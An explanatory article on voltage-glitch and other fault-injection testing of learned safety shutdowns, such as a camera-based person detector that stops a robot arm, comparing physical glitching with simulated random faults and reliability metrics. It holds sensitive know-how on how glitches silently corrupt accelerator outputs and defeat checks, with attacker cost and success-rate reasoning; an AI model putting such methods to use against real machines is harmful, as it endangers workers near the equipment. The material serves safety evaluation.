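# Voltage Glitch Testing of AI Safety Shutdowns on Embedded Accelerators

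## Learned safety shutdowns and what a voltage glitch does to a chip

A safety interlock forces a machine into a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. For example, opening a microwave oven's door trips a switch that cuts the power. In a *learned shutdown*, the decision to stop depends on the output of a trained model, usually a neural network that processes camera images or laser scans. The network often runs inside the machine or right beside it, on an accelerator, which is a chip or part of a chip built for neural networks (also called a neural processing unit, or NPU).

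Voltage glitch testing comes from embedded security. A tester briefly and deliberately disturbs a chip's supply voltage and records what goes wrong. Security researchers do this to learn whether an attacker could make a chip bypass a check or reveal a secret key. The same method could test whether a learned shutdown can stop working without anyone noticing. Nobody appears to have published that experiment on an embedded accelerator with a count of how often the shutdown still triggered. The evidence comes from related work on glitched processors, on accelerators exposed to magnetic pulses or particle beams, and on simulated faults in neural networks.

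### A person detector that stops a robot

One example of a learned safety shutdown is a robot arm in a work cell with no fence. A camera films the cell, an accelerator runs a network that finds people in the images, and the arm must stop when someone comes near. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025) describe a very similar system that they built from a commercial arm, a camera and a small Nvidia computer for AI work.

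Their software shrinks each frame to 640 by 640 pixels and feeds it to YOLOv8n, a small off-the-shelf object detector. Out come 8,400 candidate detections, each a list of 84 numbers. Four of the numbers give the position and size of a box in the image. The other 80 are raw scores, one for each kind of object that the detector can label. A standard formula turns every raw score $l$ into a number between 0 and 1:

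$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l}}$$

A candidate counts as a person if "person" is its top-scoring label and the score exceeds 0.65. The program sends the arm a command to stop if the box lies in the middle half of the image, or to slow down if it lies in the outer quarters. After three seconds without a detection, the command returns to "normal" and the arm runs at its usual speed.

Similar systems have reached factory floors, at least on trial. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a soldering robot without fencing on a live production line in South Korea for a little over five hours, during which it finished 108 motors. They describe the run as a stress test under production conditions. To reduce the risk of collisions, they added a safety network that uses laser scanner points to predict which parts of the surrounding space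 are occupied. An obstacle inside the stop zone triggers a protective stop. Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute developing its own person detector for industry, writes in a white paper that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. Relying on a network alone to protect workers from a moving arm is therefore not yet normal practice.

Safety engineers divide a stopping chain into detection, evaluation and reaction, the scheme that Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, apply at Siemens. In a conventional cell a light curtain detects the person, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and a pair of contactors (heavy-duty switches) cuts the power. Most machines are safe without power, so many breakdowns in the chain can end in a stop. (The walking robots that Ding and colleagues study are an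 exception, because they fall over.)

A learned shutdown uses a network for detection, followed by a decision rule. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, write the two steps as $d(f_\theta(x))$, where the network $f_\theta$ turns an image $x$ into probabilities and the rule $d$ turns the probabilities into an action. Their network is used to control who may pass a gate into a hazardous area. They treat a wrong label that opens the gate to the wrong person as the critical failure.

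Some failures along the robot's chain would raise an alarm. Whether a failure does so depends largely on a *watchdog*, a timer that trips unless regular signals keep resetting it.

| Link in the chain | Example of a failure | Would anything raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A cable comes loose and frames stop arriving | Yes, if the software checks for fresh frames |
| Accelerator | It hangs | Yes, if a watchdog times its replies |
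| Accelerator | It returns low scores for a person in plain view | No |
| Threshold and zone logic | The program crashes | Yes, if a watchdog covers it |
| Stop signal | The connection drops | Yes, if the receiver has a watchdog, which then stops the machine |
| Contactors | One of the pair sticks closed | Yes, if the controller monitors both; the other one still cuts the power |

The low scores are the troublesome case because they are well-formed, arrive on time, and look just like the scores for an empty cell. In the design of Badguna and colleagues, an empty cell means "normal", so the arm keeps running at its usual speed when the system misses a person. The opposite error, detecting a person who isn't there, stops the arm needlessly and interrupts production, but somebody will notice it.

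### Why the failure stays hidden

A *silent failure* is one in which the interlock no longer works and nothing in the system reports it. Ordinary machinery has these failures too. An interlock does nothing visible until the dangerous condition arises, so until then a broken one looks the same as a working one. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes a dangerous failure as "undetected" if the system's diagnostics do not reveal it. The chance that such a failure has already happened grows with time, until somebody tests the whole function and repairs any fault.

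The arithmetic is simple if such failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability that the interlock is already broken $t$ hours after its last good test is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

as long as $\lambda t$ is small. Averaged over a test interval $T$, that comes to about $\lambda T/2$. With one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average is 0.0044. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives the corresponding limits from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. For a function that a plant seldom needs, an average between 0.001 and 0.01 falls in safety integrity level 2, on a scale where 4 is the strictest.

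Intertek adds that such a function may sit idle for years. In the open robot cell that Kim and colleagues describe, by contrast, a worker came to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes, so a failed person detector would go unnoticed for at most 15 minutes. But the failure would be discovered only when someone walked up to a moving arm.

The formula also assumes that a broken interlock stays broken until someone repairs it. In a disturbed chip, however, the corruption may last for a single frame or remain in memory until the next restart. A technician who restarts the device before the yearly test would erase the evidence.

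The terms *fail-silent* and *silent failure* have nearly opposite meanings. Dependability engineers call a component fail-silent if it stops producing output when it fails, and they generally want components to behave this way. If the person detector crashes and stops producing output, its watchdog times out and the arm stops. In a silent failure, the component keeps producing output, but the output is wrong.

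### From satellites to smartcards

People studied accidental faults in chips long before they caused them on purpose. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks* (Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues, 2006) traces the subject to the 1970s, when radioactive particles were found to cause errors in chips and the aerospace industry began to worry. In *SoK*, the oldest paper that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found dates from 1975 and reports four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. In a November 1996 note, *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, Anderson and Kuhn said that they had not invented deliberate glitching and that it seemed to come from pay-TV hackers. Other cryptographers had just shown in theory that a few computing errors could reveal an encryption key, and the note explained how to do this in practice, with a kind of fault that attackers had already produced in real smartcards.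 Researchers have since built many tools that inject or simulate such faults to assess how vulnerable a device is, and voltage glitch testing is one branch of that work.

### What a drop in voltage does

Most digital chips work in step with a clock. At each tick, rows of small storage cells called registers release their values into the logic that follows. The logic computes, and at the next tick another row of registers stores whatever has arrived. Zussa, Dehbaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency of a Glitch Detector against Electromagnetic Fault Injection*, give the condition for this to work:

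$$T_{clk} > D_{clk2q} + D_{pMax} + T_{setup} + T_{skew} + T_{jitter}$$

The left side is the time between clock ticks. On the right, $D_{clk2q}$ is the time a register takes to output its value after a tick, $D_{pMax}$ is the delay along the slowest route through the logic, and $T_{setup}$ is how long a result must be stable before the next tick. The last two terms allow for ticks that reach different registers at slightly different times, and for small variations in the time between ticks. Any time left over is the *slack*.

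Logic slows down when its supply voltage falls, but the clock does not. Suppose a chip has 10 nanoseconds between ticks, its slowest route takes 8, and the other terms add up to 1, leaving 1 nanosecond of slack. If a drop in the supply makes the logic take a fifth longer, the slowest route takes 9.6 nanoseconds and the total rises to 10.6, so the result arrives too late. The register stores a value anyway, because nothing in an ordinary register checks whether the logic has finished. If the late signal changes just as the tick arrives, the register can hover between 0 and 1 before settling on either. If the signal arrives later still, the register stores the wrong value.

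A signal on a route that normally takes 4 nanoseconds would still arrive in time during the same voltage drop. So a mild glitch corrupts only some bits, and which ones depends on the circuit's layout and the data passing through it at that instant. A severe drop is more likely to reset or hang the chip, which a watchdog can detect.

The evidence for this account is good. A clock glitch violates the same timing condition by briefly shortening $T_{clk}$. *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA* compared the two methods on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry the user can configure, and found that they produced identical faults. Liu and colleagues explain that even a brief *rise* in voltage can cause faults, because the supply then oscillates and dips below its normal level. The timing condition holds for clocked logic in general, so it should also hold for an accelerator's arithmetic circuits.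 This is an inference, though, because the chip that Zussa and colleagues disturbed was running an encryption algorithm.

### How far each disturbance reaches

A voltage or clock glitch affects the whole chip or, on a chip with several supplies and clocks, every part that shares the disturbed supply or clock. Electromagnetic fault injection is more local. It uses a short magnetic pulse from a nearby coil to induce currents in the chip's power wiring, which reduces the power reaching the logic near the coil. A laser can be even more precise, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which one changed single bits.

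Zussa and colleagues compared the reach of voltage and clock glitches with that of magnetic pulses, using a small alarm circuit designed to trip when the logic becomes too slow for the clock. A single alarm was enough against voltage and clock glitches, tripping before the first fault appeared, wherever on the chip the fault was. The same alarm missed 80 of 1,935 faults caused by magnetic pulses, because the logic around it was still running at full speed while logic elsewhere on the chip was failing.

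A voltage glitch cannot target one part of the accelerator, so a tester who finds that the person detector missed a stop will struggle to tell which circuit went wrong. But the glitch also disturbs any checking circuit on the same power supply, so the test can show whether that circuit still works, which designers want to know. A magnetic pulse or a laser might leave the checking circuit untouched.

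The difference also limits how far results from one method apply to another. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, cite an earlier comparison on small deep-learning devices, in which different fault-injection methods produced overlapping but distinct patterns of failure. Magnetic results can therefore suggest what kinds of failure a voltage glitch might cause, but they are a poor guide to how often it would cause them.

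### What there is to disturb in an accelerator

A neural network spends nearly all its time multiplying inputs by *weights* (numbers set during training) and adding the products to running totals. An accelerator does many of these operations at once. *eIQ Neutron* (2025) describes a commercial design for embedded use, with four computing cores and a fast memory close to them for data and weights. A data mover carries blocks of numbers between that memory and the main memory outside, and a small control processor coordinates these parts. In the very small accelerators that *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power μNPUs* (2025) covers, the multipliers sit in a grid of processing elements, each with its own weight memory.

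*Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) reports that accelerators in mobile phones load a block of weights into the grid and hold it there while the inputs stream past. Software sets the sequence of operations in advance, so the accelerator runs with few branches, the points where a program does one thing or another, while an ordinary program has many.

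Even a modest network needs a lot of stored data. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a small image classifier that needed 568,474 stored constants and 101,840 accelerator instructions. Every image passed through a processor running Linux, the accelerator and an external memory chip without error correction. Outsiders often cannot inspect any of this on a commercial product. The Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator from Intel, has no published interface for reading its internal state, as Kučerák and colleagues note, so a tester has to work from the outputs.

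Given this structure, the effect of a glitch should depend on where it strikes. A late result in a multiplier corrupts one running total in one frame and does not affect the next frame. A wrong value among the stored weights is a *persistent fault* because it corrupts every frame that uses it until someone reloads the model. An error in the data mover could put correct numbers in the wrong place, and an error in the control processor could hang the device. Researchers usually use a simpler *fault model*, such as one flipped bit or one skipped instruction, which covers only some of these effects.

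### How a disturbance can end

A *campaign* is a planned series of fault-injection trials that produces a count of outcomes. A *masked fault* leaves the program's output unchanged. *Silent data corruption* is a wrong result returned without an error signal. A *detected failure* is a crash, hang or error that is visible to the surrounding system.

Silent data corruption can change a score without changing the decision. Suppose the detector gives a worker a raw score of 2, which the formula turns into 0.88. If a fault lowers the raw score to 1, the result is 0.73, which is still above the threshold of 0.65, so the arm stops and the corruption is *tolerable*. If the fault lowers the raw score to 0.5, the result is 0.62, and the candidate no longer counts as a person. The corruption is *critical* if the arm then fails to stop.

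Two features of the design by Badguna and colleagues should reduce the effect of a glitch. Several of the 8,400 candidates usually overlap the same worker, so the detector may still find the worker if it loses one of them. The three-second delay before the system returns to "normal" covers a lapse of a frame or two if the detector had already found the worker. It does not protect someone who walks in while the detector is failing.

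Lapses can last longer than a frame or two. Memon and colleagues put their accelerator in a proton beam and recorded seven interruptions of service and two episodes of silent corruption. In the longer episode, the classifier labelled 61 images correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving at the normal rate, one every 23 or 24 milliseconds. The process kept running, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. A scheduled reload of the chip then ended the observation, so it is unknown how long the wrong answers would have continued. This was a single episode under a proton beam, not a voltage glitch, but it shows that an accelerator can get stuck on a wrong answer while appearing to run normally, and a watchdog would not have caught it.

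Campaigns classify outcomes differently. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a simulation study of an accelerator for satellites, counts an incorrect result whenever a wrong value reaches memory, and separately classifies errors that the hardware detects and corrects. Kučerák and colleagues measure the network's accuracy and distinguish a small loss from a large one that persists until a reload. Memon and colleagues recorded only the top label for each image, so a fault that changed the scores but not the top label would have looked masked in their study but counted as an incorrect result in *Safe-NEureka*. For a learned shutdown, the output to record is the stop command. The scores behind it are also worth recording, because a worker still classified as a person with a score of 0.66 was nearly missed.

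## The case for disturbing the real device

A safety engineer could look for silent failures by flipping bits in a copy of the network and counting how many people it then misses. Security testers have good reason to distrust the result, because the copy contains little besides the network. The machine on the factory floor also contains the chip maker's closed firmware, the software that moves data in and out of the accelerator, and circuits that no public manual describes. A physical disturbance can reach all of these, even if the tester doesn't know they exist.

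### What a simulator leaves out

Simulating a fault requires choosing a fault model. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) states that the usual models of how hardware faults affect software do not describe what happens in the hardware and can miss behaviour that shows up in practice.

A simulation can cover only a narrow choice of faults because there are so many combinations. If each of the 568,474 constants in the proton-beam experiment's image classifier takes up 8 bits, there are about 4.5 million ways to flip one bit and about 10 trillion ways to flip two. No simulation can run through all the pairs, let alone larger groups, so whoever writes it has to guess which ones matter. In a real glitch, the delays in the circuit determine which values go wrong, so nobody has to guess. The tester still sees only a small sample, because a thousand glitches produce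 at most a thousand patterns of corruption, probably with many repeats.

A safety shutdown can fail even when every bit in the network is correct. Suppose a glitch causes the accelerator's driver software to repeatedly return the results for an old frame, taken when the cell was empty. The weights are correct and the scores are plausible, but the arm keeps running when a worker walks in. A test on the real machine could produce this failure, while a simulation that only corrupts weights cannot.

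There is some evidence that hardware behaves in ways that simulators miss. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) glitched a development board running a drone's rule-based fail-safe code. They found that this could suppress the safety response, and that some of the effects had not appeared in their simulator. This counts against relying on simulation alone, although a processor following fixed rules is quite different from an accelerator running a neural network. *InjectV* (2026) reasonably notes that physical experiments provide realistic evidence that an attack is feasible, while simulation provides scale and reproducibility.

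### Security equipment in a safety laboratory

Safety engineers already disturb chips on purpose. Under some of their standards, they use particle sources to make natural faults happen more often. Colin O'Flynn (2021), in *EMFI for safety-critical testing of automotive systems*, argued that desktop equipment for electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) can do a similar job faster because it gives testers more control. He assumes that the faults security testers inject are analogous to natural ones. Faster testing would help, since the proton-beam experiment produced only two episodes of silent corruption.

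O'Flynn tested a car's control computer and reported recreating a highly publicised safety problem that other techniques could not easily reproduce. Hackaday's *Recreating the Stuck Throttle Problem on a Toyota* (2022) identifies the problem as unintended acceleration. In most modern cars, a computer reads the accelerator pedal's position and opens the throttle accordingly, with no cable between the two. On O'Flynn's test bench, a magnetic pulse caused a persistent memory fault that the computer did not seem able to recognise or clear, and the computer apparently raised no alarm. The throttle eventually opened fully and stayed open until someone switched the computer off and on again. In *EMFI-Triggered Software Faults* (2025), O'Flynn said that he used the word "bug" loosely, because what he had produced was corrupted data.

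The example supports black-box testing, in which the tester observes only what goes into a product and what comes out. *Automotive Testing & Cybersecurity*, a web page from O'Flynn's company NewAE Technology, describes safety and security tests on two production control computers without special instrumentation or debugging access. Someone who has bought a closed accelerator for a robot cell similarly cannot read its internal state, but they can disturb the chip and check whether the arm still stops for a person-shaped target.

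The best argument for using this method in safety work is that a computer responds to a wrong value in the same way whatever caused it. If no check catches corrupted data that a magnetic pulse put in memory, none will catch the same data when a cosmic ray puts it there. A test that reveals a missing check therefore also reveals a vulnerability to natural faults, but only if the injected fault resembles one that could occur naturally. This condition is the weak point of O'Flynn's analogy.

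Safety analysis commonly assumes that faults flip random bits in memory, but O'Flynn himself has suggested that this may depend on the experimental set-up. *EMMap* (2025) summarises his experiments as showing that the physical characteristics of the set-up strongly influence how faults behave. Random bit flips, or a stuck throttle, may therefore partly reflect the equipment used, and magnetic pulses are no more neutral a choice than simulated bit flips. O'Flynn also disturbed an ordinary processor with a magnetic pulse, so his result supports glitching an accelerator's power supply only by analogy.

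The case for testing real devices also serves commercial interests. NewAE Technology sells the equipment that O'Flynn recommends and promotes it as a way to validate safety-critical code on finished devices. Keysight's *Future of Fault Injection*, a webinar page from another vendor, calls fault injection attacks "practical and effective" even against fast multicore chips. This does not make the demonstrations false, but vendors have little reason to publicise the products that their equipment failed to disturb.

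The basic claim also has support from outside the vendors. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) showed that supply glitches could defeat the start-up security of the Nvidia Tegra X2, which belongs to a chip family used for embedded AI. Nvidia reproduced the result despite its commercial interest in the attack failing, and said that its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures.

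### Who can get at the device

A common objection to fault-injection results is that the attacker must first get hold of the hardware, and O'Flynn concedes much of this. According to the summary of his talk *Bam the BAM*, his attack on a car's control computer needed "extensive physical access". In *BAM BAM!! On reliability of EMFI for in-situ automotive ECU attacks*, he writes that attacks may be easy to demonstrate in a laboratory, but that designers need to know how far they apply in real environments before deciding how much protection is worth the effort. He then took an attack from the laboratory to conditions more like a garage workbench.

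In *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, Breier and Hou (2022) looked for the cheapest published method of causing each type of fault in each type of chip, and noted whether it worked remotely. They concluded that the attacks are practical in many scenarios, especially for someone with physical access, and that the equipment often costs less than $1,000. Voltage glitching was the cheapest method for an attacker holding the device, but it requires access to the power line and may require deep knowledge of the chip.

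Laser equipment normally costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the attacker usually has to open the chip's package. Laboratories that certify security-critical chips use lasers anyway. Breier and Hou explain that it is often useful to assume a highly motivated and capable attacker. Under this assumption, a high price does not rule out an attack.

Their survey is good evidence of what the cheapest known attack costs, but much weaker evidence of how well a typical product would resist, because it collects published successes and leaves out devices that researchers tried to attack and gave up on. "Practical" in their title means that an attack is affordable and achievable, not that it is common.

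Physical access is not always necessary. Breier and Hou describe attacks in which software misuses a chip's own power management to push its voltage or clock speed outside safe limits, though in 2022 they found no remote method for most combinations of chip and fault. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) confirms that remote injection is possible, though typically less precise than direct methods. Earlier in 2022, Delarea and Oren considered a tampered replacement part that the owner installs without knowing, in *Practical, Low-Cost Fault Injection Attacks on Personal Smart Devices*. *Parameterization of Fault Adversary Models* cites work showing that one kind of attacker researchers had considered unrealistic is more feasible than they thought.

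Most of this evidence, however, concerns ordinary processors. In their 2026 study of Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, Kučerák, Breier and Hou write that the response of commercial accelerators to brief hardware disturbances remains poorly characterised in the open literature. They knew of only one earlier feasibility study on the chip inside that device.

The objection that glitching requires physical access is strong when a test of a learned shutdown concerns sabotage, but weak when it concerns accidental faults. A saboteur who can open the robot's control cabinet has simpler ways to disable the interlock, although many of them, such as unplugging the camera, would raise an alarm in a well-designed system. In a test for accidental faults, the tester owns the machine and uses the access only to produce a fault that might otherwise take years to appear.

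### Whether it can happen and how often it does

A security evaluation asks whether a determined person could cause the failure, and what money, skill and access it would take. One success that others can repeat is enough to answer yes. The success rate can be low, because attackers can often try again. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch that works 1% of the time can be more useful than one that works 10% of the time, if the attacker can repeat it much faster. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

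$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. An attacker might get fewer attempts against a learned shutdown, since a glitch that hangs the accelerator should make the watchdog stop the arm.

A safety engineer asks how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause it. That depends on how often disturbances occur as well as on what they do. If disturbances of kind $k$ reach the machine $r_k$ times a year, and each has a probability $q_k$ of silently disabling the shutdown, the yearly rate of silent failures is

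$$\lambda = \sum_k r_k\, q_k$$

A glitch test can estimate $q_k$ for the kind of disturbance the tester used, but not $r_k$, the rate at which such disturbances occur in service. Suppose 2% of glitches make the robot miss a person. If similar disturbances occur in the factory once a year, the machine will fail silently about once in 50 years. If they occur once in 10,000 years, it will do so about once in 500,000 years.

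Even the 2% may be misleading, because security testers adjust the disturbance until something goes wrong. Natural disturbances occur at arbitrary times and strengths, and most of them probably do less harm than a tuned one. The failure rate in a tuned test therefore depends partly on the tester's skill.

The Toyota case shows how different the two questions can be. The US road-safety regulator asked NASA whether weaknesses in the carmaker's electronic throttle could cause unintended acceleration and, if so, whether this could realistically happen to drivers. In *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), NASA paid particular attention to failures that would leave no diagnostic code. Unlike a black-box tester, the investigators had unrestricted access to the design and the source code.

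They described two ways the throttle might open without the car recording a fault code. Two specific electrical faults could occur together in the pedal sensors, or the main processor could malfunction in a way the separate monitor failed to detect. They searched more than 280,000 lines of software for anything that could cause the second failure and found nothing. They also bought six cars from owners who had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above the levels required for certification. Some of the engines slowed or stalled, but none of the cars accelerated.

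NASA found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings drivers had described. It concluded that this "does not mean it could not occur", but that the electronics were not a likely cause. O'Flynn's bench result is compatible with both conclusions. It is evidence that corrupted memory can hold a throttle open on the computer he tested, but it does not show whether this ever happened on a road.

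Such failures are too rare for testers to wait for them. Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once per 100,000 vehicles a year. At that rate, NASA's six cars would have produced one report in roughly 17,000 years. Driver reports also don't reliably measure how often vehicles fail. NASA found that reports increased when the subject was in the news, but did not increase consistently across Toyota's models when the company introduced the electronic throttle.

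Showing that a failure is possible can still be enough to change a design. If a manufacturer claims that the watchdog catches every accelerator failure, a single glitch that leaves the arm running past a person with no alarm refutes the claim, even if nobody knows how often such glitches occur in factories. A tester can also apply the same disturbance to several versions of a product and compare them. O'Flynn promised an example in *Bam the BAM*, with several configurations of a control computer that resisted magnetic pulses better. The ranking might change under another kind of disturbance, so a designer worried about the power supply would have to repeat the comparison with voltage glitches.

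## The case for modelling random faults

Comparing several versions of a product under the same disturbance shows which one resists it best, but a manufacturer also has to show that the best one is safe enough to work beside people. Safety standards express "safe enough" largely as a rate, and tuning a glitch until the robot fails to detect a person does not measure that rate. Reliability engineers therefore begin with natural faults whose frequency they can measure. They simulate very large numbers of these faults in a model of the chip or the network and count how many change the result.

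Simulation also lets an engineer follow a wrong value from the register where it started through every layer of the network, while a physical test of a closed accelerator shows only the final output.

### Failures per billion hours

The usual unit is the *failure-in-time rate* (FIT), the expected number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Intel's *SEU Mitigation User Guide* (2024) gives the example of a chip design with 5,000 FIT, or one event every 200,000 hours (about 23 years). Rates add up if the events are independent, so ten such chips have a combined rate of 50,000 FIT. The events in Intel's example are radiation upsets, many of which do no harm.

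The limits for dangerous failures are much lower. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets them at 100 FIT for safety levels B and C and 10 FIT for level D, the strictest (Texas Instruments, 2020). The hardware part of the standard applies to custom chips and FPGAs (ISO, 2018), so it should also apply to an accelerator in a car. Robot cells follow other standards, but their failure rates can also be expressed in FIT. An interlock with one undetected dangerous failure per million hours has a rate of 1,000 FIT.

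Ten FIT means one failure in about 11,400 years. Even a thousand prototypes running continuously would take more than a decade to produce one, so the manufacturer has to calculate the rate. The calculation starts with how often natural disturbances flip bits. Testers measure this by putting the chip in a particle beam far more intense than natural radiation and scaling the count down. Infineon's *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial Failure Rates* explains that a neutron sets off a burst of charge in a memory cell, and the stored bit flips if the pulse is too strong for the cell's transistors to restore the voltage.

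Voltage drops are harder to treat this way. They depend on the factory's wiring, the machine's power supply and the layout of the circuit board, so a rate measured at one site may not hold at another. The reliability engineers' method is attractive mainly because it produces a rate, so it is much less attractive for power disturbances than for radiation.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

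The *vulnerability factor* is the probability that a fault in a given place changes the output. If part $i$ of a chip suffers raw faults at a rate of $F_i$ FIT and has a vulnerability factor $V_i$, the rate of harmful faults is

$$\lambda = \sum_i F_i V_i$$

A chip with 1,000 FIT of raw faults and a vulnerability factor of 1% would have 10 FIT of harmful faults, which would use up the whole level D budget.

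For an ordinary processor, engineers check whether flipping each bit at each clock tick would make the program's result wrong, then average the yes-or-no answers. A network's accuracy can fall by any amount, so Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, used the accuracy that remains after a fault. Other researchers measure the share of faults that change the network's top label.

The factor varies greatly from one part of a chip to another. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an accelerator with 8-bit weights and inputs. In each trial they flipped one register bit at a random clock tick and compared the answer with that of a fault-free run. In a simple network that reads handwritten digits, up to about 25% of the faults in the 32-bit registers that accumulate the products changed the answer, while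 faults in the 8-bit registers rarely did. A 32-bit register can hold much larger numbers, so a single flip can cause a larger error, and a running total stays in its register longer, so there is more time for a fault to hit it.

The result also depends on the network. With a more redundant network reading the same digits, the worst figure fell to about 2.5%. With a version of that network trained to classify small colour photographs, it rose to 30%. The photograph network was right only 70.8% of the time, against 98.6% for digits. Jonckers and colleagues think this is the likely reason, because a small numerical error can change the answer when the correct label scores only slightly higher than the next. A manufacturer who retrains a person detector would therefore need a new vulnerability factor, even if the chip stayed the same.

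### Where to put the fault

Engineers can inject faults at several levels, from the network's own numbers down to the silicon.

| Level | Where the fault goes | What the tester can observe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weights and intermediate values | Every number in the network | The chip's registers and control signals |
| Instruction | Registers and operations of the compiled program | Each step of the program | How an accelerator spreads the work over its circuits |
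| Circuit description | Any register or signal in the simulated design | Every signal at every clock tick | Everything outside the simulated design |
| Particle beam | Whatever the particles hit on the real device | Outputs, logs and error reports | Where the fault began and how it spread |

Software injection is fast, and engineers can use it before the chip exists. Instruction-level tools are slower. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, cite one that lengthens a run by 68% on average, and object that such tools still do not model how the hardware divides up a calculation. A single flipped bit in a hardware register can corrupt many of a layer's outputs, while a software tool may change only one.

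A register-transfer level description of the circuit captures such effects because it specifies every register and the logic between them. But simulating it is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the network in software, according to Tyagi and colleagues. The simulation also requires the design files, which the buyer of a closed accelerator doesn't have.

An FPGA can speed up fault injection by running the circuit description as real hardware. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) did this with NVDLA, an open accelerator design from Nvidia, and forced chosen multipliers to output 0, 1 or −1. Classifying an image took 4.59 milliseconds, the same as without the injection circuitry. At that speed, a million trials take less than 80 minutes.

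A particle beam is the most realistic of these methods, but it reveals little about how a fault spreads. When their accelerator output "bird" 39 times in a row, Memon and colleagues could not tell from their records whether the cause was a corrupted constant in the model, a stuck adder, an instruction stream that skipped layers or something else. A circuit simulation could have identified the cause, because the tester chooses which register to corrupt and can watch what follows. *Safe-NEureka*, for example, simulated 100,000 randomly chosen faults and traced the errors that still reached memory to the voting and error-correction circuits meant to prevent them.

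But nobody would have known to simulate the "bird" episode before it happened. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a digit-reading network abruptly lost accuracy in two of six long runs under a neutron beam, possibly because of faults that the accompanying simulations did not include.

### Every possible fault in one layer

Tyagi and colleagues argued that the popular software tools draw their faults with the wrong probabilities. These tools typically give each weight or intermediate value an equal chance of being picked. In a chip, a natural fault corrupts whatever value is in the affected register at that moment, so values that stay in registers longer are more likely to be hit.

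They pictured this as a grid with a row for every register and a column for every clock tick. A fault is a pin dropped on the grid at random. If all registers are equally prone to faults and always in use, the chance of hitting a particular value is

$$p = L \times R \times \frac{1}{n}$$

Here $L$ is the layer's share of the network's multiplications, which approximates its share of the running time. $R$ is the share of registers that hold values of a given type, such as weights, and $n$ is the number of values of that type in the layer. In the simulated accelerator, 30.56% of the registers held weights. In a layer with 20% of the multiplications and 10,000 weights, each weight would have about 6 chances in a million of being the one hit. In YOLOv3, an object detector, a weight in the first convolution layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

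The expected accuracy after a fault is then a weighted average,

$$A = \sum_j p_j a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the accuracy that remains when the fault hits value $j$.

To check the probabilities, the team simulated a fault in every bit of every register at every clock tick for a synthetic 7×7 convolution layer. This took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 hours of processor time. For layers from real networks, they used 332,000 randomly sampled faults. The correlation between the formula and the simulations was 0.9998.

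This is strong evidence that the formula predicts where random faults strike. The accuracy check was much smaller, with two complete networks and 20 images. For the larger network, ResNet-18, the formula predicted 87.0% accuracy after a fault, and the circuit simulation gave 88.4%. The formula's figure includes a correction for idle registers, without which it was 82.8%.

The 216,000 hours for one layer amount to about 25 years on a single processor. Testing every fault in a full network is infeasible at circuit level and hardly more practical in software. Tyagi and colleagues estimated that MobileNet, a compact image classifier, has 3.5 billion possible software faults. At one second each, testing them all would take 111 years. Any figure for a full network of that size therefore comes from a sample and depends on how the engineers drew it.

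### Sampling whole networks

Researchers have since reduced the number of faults they need and the effort each one takes. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduced the number by accounting for the value that a fault corrupts. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, but the same flip turns 3 into almost zero. Their method groups values that a flip affects similarly, then takes more samples from groups that are common or in which the effect is hard to predict.

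*TreeFI* checks its method on ResNet8, a network small enough that all 9.4 million faults in its intermediate values could be tested. The method needed 34,934 faults and 28 minutes to produce estimates within the target margin of one percentage point, while an earlier sampling method took over seven hours. For DeiT-Base, a much larger network, *TreeFI* cut the number of faults to test from 232 million to about 27,000.

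One percentage point is a wide margin when the true vulnerability factor may be below 1%, although the average errors on ResNet8 were much smaller. Bires and colleagues also state that they did not set out to test whether single flipped bits are realistic. They used 32-bit numbers, while many embedded accelerators use 8-bit integers.

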